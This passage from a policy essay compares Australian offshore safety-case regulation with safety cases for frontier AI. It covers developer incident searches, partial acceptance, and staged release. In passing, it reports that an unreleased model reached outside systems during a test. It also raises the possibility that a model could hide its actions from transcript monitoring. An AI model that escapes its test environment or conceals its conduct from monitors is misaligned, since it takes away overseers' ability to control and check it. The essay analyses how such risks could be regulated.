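Australia's validators have a similar weakness, but NOPSEMA must agree to the scope of their work, and they can usually rely on a published code. An AI evaluator has no such code and often has to invent the test, run it and decide what the result means, so two honest evaluators may reach different answers. Australia's example therefore supports using outside experts under a regulator that controls what they examine, but it does not suggest that they can replace agreed standards.

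### Starting with thin evidence

Supporters of AI safety cases can reply that Britain and Australia also introduced offshore safety cases without good data. Governments would have had to wait for more disasters to get a long failure record.

The reply is right about timing but overstates the likeness. At the start, nobody knew exactly how often North Sea compressors leaked, but engineers understood why steel cracks and how gas burns, and they could test a valve and trust the result. AI developers lack much of the equivalent knowledge about their systems, and more years of incident reports may not supply it.

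One advantage of frontier AI is that a developer can keep a record of nearly everything its models do. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. No platform operator could re-examine its equipment's past in such detail. The search would be less reassuring if a model could hide what it was doing. Anthropic also used its own AI, Claude, to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first stage.

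Buhl and colleagues' more radical reply is that a developer should not release a very capable model if nobody can make an adequate safety case for it. On this view, a regulator is still needed when the evidence is weak, because it can refuse the model. Barrett and colleagues similarly suggest that it may be useful to establish that people cannot understand a highly advanced system. The logic is sound, but a regulator that refused every leading model would come under heavy pressure to lower its standard. Without agreed criteria, outsiders would find it hard to tell when it had done so.

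A less drastic option is for the regulator to accept a safety case for only part of what the developer wants to do, such as training but not release, or release to a limited group. Developers already make decisions of this kind. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic offers everyone Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards, but offers Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, only to people and organisations it has vetted.

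Limiting the scope makes the assessor's job easier, because 200 known customers can do fewer unexpected things than 100 million unknown users. It helps less if the model might cause harm inside the developer's own systems, because that danger begins before any customer has access.

NOPSEMA, however, rarely accepts part of a safety case or attaches conditions, and prefers to reject a case that has gaps. An AI regulator could hardly do the same, since almost every early safety case would have gaps. It would have to rely on partial and conditional acceptance, which NOPSEMA has barely tried. It would also need its own way to check that developers kept to the conditions. Anthropic's filters were missing from its contractors' conversations for eleven months, and a regulator that depended on the company's reports would not have learned of this before the company did.
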